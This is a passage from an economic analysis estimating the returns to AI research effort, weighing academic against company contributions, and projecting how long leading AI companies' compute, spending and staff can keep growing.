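### University ideas in the companies' models

Companies have adopted many university ideas that work at every scale. Researchers at the University of Toronto introduced layer normalization in 2016. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, also worked at Google. Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich developed a simpler version, RMSNorm, which Meta used in its LLaMA models. FlashAttention came mainly from Stanford University. But rotary embeddings, the other improvement in Sanderson and colleagues' group of three, came from a Chinese company,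 Zhuiyi Technology.

Universities also contributed to the improvements that need a lot of compute. The Transformer relies on attention, a method that lets a model draw on the most relevant words in a text. Researchers working with Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal developed an influential early version for translation in 2014, three years before Google's Transformer paper. Google's researchers removed the older network around attention and used attention throughout, which made the model much easier to train on many chips at once.

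Mixture-of-experts models go back even further, to 1991, when researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto published the basic idea. Google researchers later worked out how to spread the experts across many chips, and found that such a model trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary one. Sanderson and colleagues find that the method gives its greatest benefits in models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Four H100s, a typical number of GPUs for an academic project, would need more than nine months at peak speed to perform that many.

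It's hard to say how much of this sevenfold gain is due to universities. Without the original idea there might have been nothing to scale up, but someone at Google might also have thought of it. Without the companies' chips and engineers, the idea would have remained a minor technique. The answer depends on what would have happened if academia had done slightly less research, and we can't learn that from a history of who invented what.

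Academics can also discover a compute-dependent method without being able to show that it is useful. Sanderson and colleagues point out that researchers often first find such methods in small experiments. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is an example, although it came from Google. Its inventor tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had memory to spare, so the benefits weren't obvious. It became important once models were much larger. A company that finds a promising method can try it at a larger scale, while a university group may have to publish it and hope that a company tests it at that scale.

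Companies may not need full-sized experiments either. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If Josephson is right, Davidson's argument applies to the companies but not to most universities.

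The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would take an academic project with four GPUs about 80 years. Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for a model that performed no better, so DeepSeek is often cited as proof that good algorithms can make up for a lack of chips. But DeepSeek also relied heavily on methods that work best at scale, including mixture of experts.

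This evidence suggests that academia's weight is well below its share of papers, but probably not zero. Weights around 9% seem plausible. Ho and Whitfill are probably right about the direction of the correction, but there is no good evidence that it is large.

### Paper counts as a measure of the whole field

Another approach is to count everyone who publishes in a field, whether they work at a university or a company. This avoids choosing a weight for academia. Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, to count the people who published relevant papers. They compared the growth in that number with estimates of how fast efficiency had improved.

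| Field and period | Doubling time of efficiency | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Programs for solving logic problems, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and linear programming is a method for finding the best way to allocate resources.)

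Erdil and colleagues had only one number for each field's output, its average rate of improvement, so they used Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it using the data. The starting range for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed this range a great deal, but the results still depend partly on the starting assumptions. Epoch AI puts more weight on the estimate of 0.83 for Stockfish, where the data are much better.

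Ho and Whitfill used the same method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but describe their input as the number of papers rather than authors. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. Chan and colleagues give these 90% intervals around the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
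- 1.07 to 3.21

Chan and colleagues don't say which interval belongs to which field. The last interval must be for language models, because Ho and Whitfill write that language models had the highest central estimate and an interval entirely above 1. At face value, this is the best evidence in Ho and Whitfill's essay for an intelligence explosion.

There is good reason to be cautious about the estimate of r, which is λ divided by β. The estimate of λ averages 1.40 across the three fields, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but they hope that r is still about right because errors in λ and β may cancel out.

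The data also can't show that the number of papers has any effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues tested the whole US economy, using decades of data, and couldn't rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. For the AI fields, they had only a single growth rate as the output, so they couldn't carry out a useful test.

For language models, paper counts probably make r too high. Universities write most AI papers, while companies keep much of their work secret, so the count mainly reflects the slower-growing sector. It also leaves out the growth of compute. In the worked example, giving academia all the weight would produce an r of 1.86, close to the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. Their estimate from OpenAI's inputs is too low if academic research matters, so the true value may lie between that estimate and the one from paper counts, provided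 that efficiency did triple each year.

Some errors in paper counts instead make r too low. If researchers each publish more papers than they used to, the number of papers grows faster than research labour. Counting authors avoids this problem but gives someone who contributed to one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher.

Which papers are included can matter even more. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a field is new, a narrow measure often grows much faster than a broad one because the narrow one starts from a low base. Their figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors working on it with deep learning grew about 1.9x a year. The total number of AI publications grew only 9% a year between 2013 and 2023. If we used that 9% as the growth of effort behind language models, r would be about 13, which is implausibly high.

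A broader count doesn't always raise r, though. As Chan and colleagues note, the effect depends on whether the fields left out grew at a different rate from those included. Research on computer vision clearly helped language models, but most vision papers had nothing to do with them. Nobody has found a principled way to decide which papers to count.

### From paper counts to a forecast

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied on the author counts for *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), their report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and mentioned an unpublished analysis that suggested the value for language models was at least as high.

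They then adjusted the estimate for what it leaves out. Improvements after a model's initial training and methods that make models run faster could as much as double r. New capabilities, as opposed to doing the same tasks with less compute, could plausibly double it again. This gave them a best guess of about 1 to 4 for r.

Eth and Davidson finally halved their range for r, to between 0.5 and 2, because compute would not grow in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill's method would divide the earlier range by three, giving 0.3 to 1.3. Part of the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

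Forethought also gives a reason the historical data might be misleading. Each increase in available compute may have made new, easy improvements possible. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would run out of these, and r would fall. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since the largest gains they found grew with compute.

The author counts determine only a small part of Forethought's final range. The upward adjustments raise the starting estimate by up to a factor of four, the downward one lowers it by a factor of two, and all of them are judgements. Counting academic researchers more accurately would improve the starting estimate but leave most of the uncertainty.

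### Computing capital and computer scientists

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) measured the inputs without using papers. For labour, they used the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working in the United States. For compute, they divided private investment in computers by the price of computing power and allowed for old machines going out of use. Like Ho and Whitfill, they combined the two as a weighted average in logs, but they gave compute a weight of only 0.2.

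The weight of 0.2 on compute comes from official statistics on firms that provide research services, which pay about 80% of the value they produce to their employees. At that weight, compute has to double five times to double output on its own. Douglas and Verstyuk use this to explain why AI papers and patents have doubled only about every ten years while computing power has doubled about every two.

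They treat papers as an output of research, whereas Ho and Whitfill treat them as an input. Both choices are understandable, since a paper takes work to produce and also contains results. But if papers are mainly an output, dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in the number of papers compares two outputs and doesn't measure the returns to effort.

Douglas and Verstyuk don't estimate r, and their inputs would probably make it too high. They assume a constant share of all computing goes to AI, although they note that this understates recent growth. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Their labour series also includes many computer scientists and systems analysts who don't work on AI. Most don't, and the number who do has almost certainly grown faster than the profession as a whole. Their compute series leaves out government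 machines, so it covers the whole economy better than it covers academia.

The low weight on compute may still suit universities better than the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. A typical academic project has a few GPUs and several people, so labour is probably a larger part of its costs. If compute has a weight of 0.2 in academia, and compute grows 1.8x a year and labour 9%, as before, academic effort grows at only 0.19 a year. Giving academia a weight of 5% would then raise r to 1, and a weight of 20% would raise it to 1.15.

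## How long can the companies' inputs keep growing this fast?

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's stock only while the company can increase its share of that stock, either by buying or renting a larger share of the new chips or by renting existing ones from their owners.

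### How much of the world's compute the leading companies use

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. The five largest developers (these two plus Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) probably used less than half.

These shares depend on how many of the chips sold were already running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in operation if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI's September estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 2.9 million H100e, which is 18% of the installed total with a three-month delay and 24% with a six-month delay. The five developers together had 38% or 51%, so they had less than half only if chips were installed fairly quickly.

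The rest of the world's compute runs image and video generators, models for biology and robotics, systems that choose posts and advertisements, and smaller companies' language models, among other things. Much of it belongs to companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but still rent out compute. Google and SpaceX both supply Anthropic.

Josh You illustrates the limit with two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After about five years and seven months, they would need every AI chip in the world.

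### How fast the world's supply is growing

The world's supply of AI compute may not keep tripling every year, because sales of new capacity are growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that they had grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. The installed stock is still growing a little faster than sales. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, but that period includes the 2023 surge in sales.

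If the stock tripled in 2025, two thirds of the world's capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. If sales now grow 2.5x every year and nobody retires old chips, the stock will grow 2.7x in 2026, 2.6x in 2027 and about 2.5x a year soon after. The table shows how this affects the two companies in the illustration if they start from 20% at the end of 2025 and keep quadrupling their compute.

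| End of year | Share if the world's stock triples each year | Share if chip sales grow 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 30% |
| 2027 | 36% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 74% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100% |

If supply grows more slowly, the two companies would reach the limit of total supply in 2029 instead of 2031. The shortage would affect them earlier, because they would need 92% of all the new capacity sold in 2028. If the five largest developers quadrupled their compute every year from a combined starting share of 38%, they would have almost 90% of the total by the end of 2027 and reach the limit in 2028.

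The 2.5x figure could easily change. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in sales has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Growth in a single quarter can also be misleading. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

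### Capital, chips and power

Once the leading developers have taken most of the available chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the whole industry would have to quadruple its output every year. Josh You calculates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double each year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. If performance per dollar improves at its usual 1.3x a year, spending would have to triple. It would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to about $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, which is over 8% of the world's current economic output.

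Actual spending is growing much more slowly than that, though still very fast. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta should spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Chang (2026), *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. That is nearly three times as much as in 2024, or growth of about 1.7x a year. The growth has been regular enough that a projection made in February for the first quarter of 2026 was off by less than 1%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

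Forecasts for 2027 vary partly because they cover different companies. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If chips kept their share of this spending and improved at the usual rate, 60% more money would buy about 2.1 times as much new computing capacity, a slowdown from 2.5 times.

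The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own earnings, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at five large US technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency S&P expects six companies to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027. S&P also expects their free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

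Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for computing capacity that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. The largest part of the debt is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money as the chips arrive, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go towards the debt.

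Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. But Broadcom guaranteed most of the TPU debt, promising to cover losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that protection, and they charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Some of the difference is because the unprotected lenders are last in line for repayment.

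Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 GW for AI companies in this way by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would cost around $700 billion. If lenders wanted the same protection, suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it, and one deal isn't enough to tell whether they could.

An article in The Information instead describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical site at $38 billion. The article introduces a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out chips and are much smaller than Google or Amazon. Such companies may well find it harder to borrow than a developer with Anthropic's revenue growth and Broadcom's backing.

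Companies also have to wait for new capacity to be built, however much they spend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Data centres also need electricity, and The Information reports that many of the planned multi-gigawatt sites won't reach full power for years. Delays have already had a small effect on spending. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

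### What the companies plan

OpenAI's plans imply slower growth after 2026. It expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power would grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, compared with about 3.1x a year over the previous two years. More efficient chips would make its compute grow faster than its power, at around 3.3x a year if compute per megawatt keeps rising by a third each year.

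OpenAI's longer-term spending plans suggest a sharper slowdown. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that OpenAI now projects $750 billion of compute spending by 2030. If this is the total for 2026 to 2030, and OpenAI spends $50 billion of it in 2026, the remaining $700 billion would allow spending to grow about 1.6x a year, and compute about 2x a year if prices fall as usual. But OpenAI has already raised the projection from $600 billion and could raise it again.

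OpenAI has also leased a campus planned for 10 GW, more than five times its total capacity at the end of 2025, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The lease is better evidence of OpenAI's ambitions than of how soon the chips will be running. In November 2026, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the US elections, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

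Anthropic has more room to grow quickly because it started from a smaller base. In April 2026 it signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts. About 1 GW of Amazon's chips was due that year. The agreements run over several years, so they don't show how fast Anthropic's compute will grow in any one year.

### Why staff can't double every year

In *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, Heninger "recklessly" extrapolated the growth in the companies' staff:

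| July of year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 2030 | 210,000 | 160,000 | 30,000 |
| 2033 | 1.8 million | 2.4 million | 80,000 |
| 2047 | 32 billion | 600 billion | 8 million |

The figures for 2047 are impossible, since OpenAI alone would employ several times the world's population. The figures for 2033 are very large but not impossible. Walmart has 2.1 million employees, Amazon has 1.56 million, and the US technology industry employs 6.4 million people in total. Heninger therefore sees no hard limit on hiring before 2033, though particular skills could be in short supply.

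The results depend heavily on the starting data. With the lower headcounts from press reports, OpenAI would have only 180,000 employees in 2033, but Anthropic would have 9.4 million, more than the whole US technology industry has now.

Research staff would probably hit a limit well before total staff, because it takes years to become a good AI researcher, while Walmart and Amazon can train most new employees in weeks. A company could grow quickly by hiring researchers from its competitors, but that wouldn't add to the field's total labour. Cost would matter too. If each employee cost $300,000 a year, 1.8 million employees would cost $540 billion a year, almost three quarters of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute by 2030.

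Staff pay is not much of a constraint on hiring yet. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that revenue per employee was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, both higher than at any large public technology company.

Job advertisements give the most current view of the companies' hiring plans, and Epoch AI archives OpenAI's and Anthropic's every day, according to its *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI had about 700 open roles in March 2026. If it had around 5,000 employees then, as the press counts suggest, it would have to fill 700 roles every seven weeks to double its staff in a year. This is possible but gets harder as the company grows, because doubling from 50,000 employees in a year would mean hiring almost a thousand people a week.

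### What a slowdown would do to research effort

Compute has a weight of 0.67 in Ho and Whitfill's measure of OpenAI's research effort, so slower compute growth has a large effect on that measure. In the first two rows of the table, staff keeps growing at 2.3x a year (a log growth rate of 0.85). The other rows use Google DeepMind's staff growth rate of 1.4x a year.

| Compute growth per year | Staff growth per year | Log growth rate of effort | Effort growth per year |
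|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.3x | 1.21 | 3.4x |
| 2.5x | 2.3x | 0.89 | 2.4x |
| 2.5x | 1.4x | 0.72 | 2.1x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 0.58 | 1.8x |

A fall in compute growth from 4x to 2.5x therefore cuts the growth of effort by about a quarter, even if hiring doesn't slow. With returns to research (r) of 0.96, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 2.4x a year instead of 3.2x. A hundredfold gain would then take 5.4 years instead of 4. If ideas get harder to find at the rate assumed earlier (a β of 1), about two thirds of the slowdown would come within a year.

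A company could delay a slowdown in the growth of its research compute by moving chips from customers to research. If research's share of compute rose from 50% to 60% in a year when total compute grew 2.5x, research compute would grow 3x. But the company could raise research's share only a few times, and serving fewer customers would reduce the revenue that pays for new chips.

Progress could continue even if spending on chips stayed flat after 2027, because each year's purchases would add to the stock and chips would keep improving. In the scenario where sales grow 2.5x a year until then, the world's stock would grow about 1.8x in 2028 and 1.6x in 2029.

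### Could agents and better algorithms make up the difference?

AI agents could add research labour much faster than companies can hire people. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models. If 1% of them worked on AI research, there would be at least 330,000 agents doing so, compared with a few thousand human researchers.

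Total research labour would have to grow about sixfold a year, instead of 2.3-fold, to offset a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2.5x. OpenAI may have managed something like this in 2026, depending on how much an hour of an agent's work is worth. Sustaining it would be harder, since three such years would multiply labour by more than 200. The world's capacity to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in the latest year, so the agents would also have to get better at research. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, even a sixfold increase might not be enough.

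Better algorithms could help by reducing the compute each experiment needs. However, algorithms were already improving quickly while OpenAI's compute was quadrupling. To offset slower growth in compute, they would have to improve even faster while research effort grew more slowly. That could happen if AI systems made researchers much more productive, or if r is well above 1.

### The fading effect of the sector mix

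The private sector's rising share has also sped up the growth of total compute, but little of this effect remains. In the earlier GPU cluster example, the total's log growth rate was 0.92 when companies had 80% of the capacity, and it can rise only another 0.07, to the companies' own rate. If private capacity kept growing 2.7x a year and public capacity 1.8x, companies would have 95% of the capacity around the end of 2028. Leaving out the public sector would then overstate the total's log growth rate by only about 0.02.

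Even if companies still rely on academic ideas, slower growth at the companies would reduce the error from leaving academia out. If academia has a weight of 20% and its effort grows at 0.59 a year, ignoring it overstates the growth of total effort by 0.12 when the companies' effort grows at 1.21, and by 0.06 when the companies' effort grows at 0.89.
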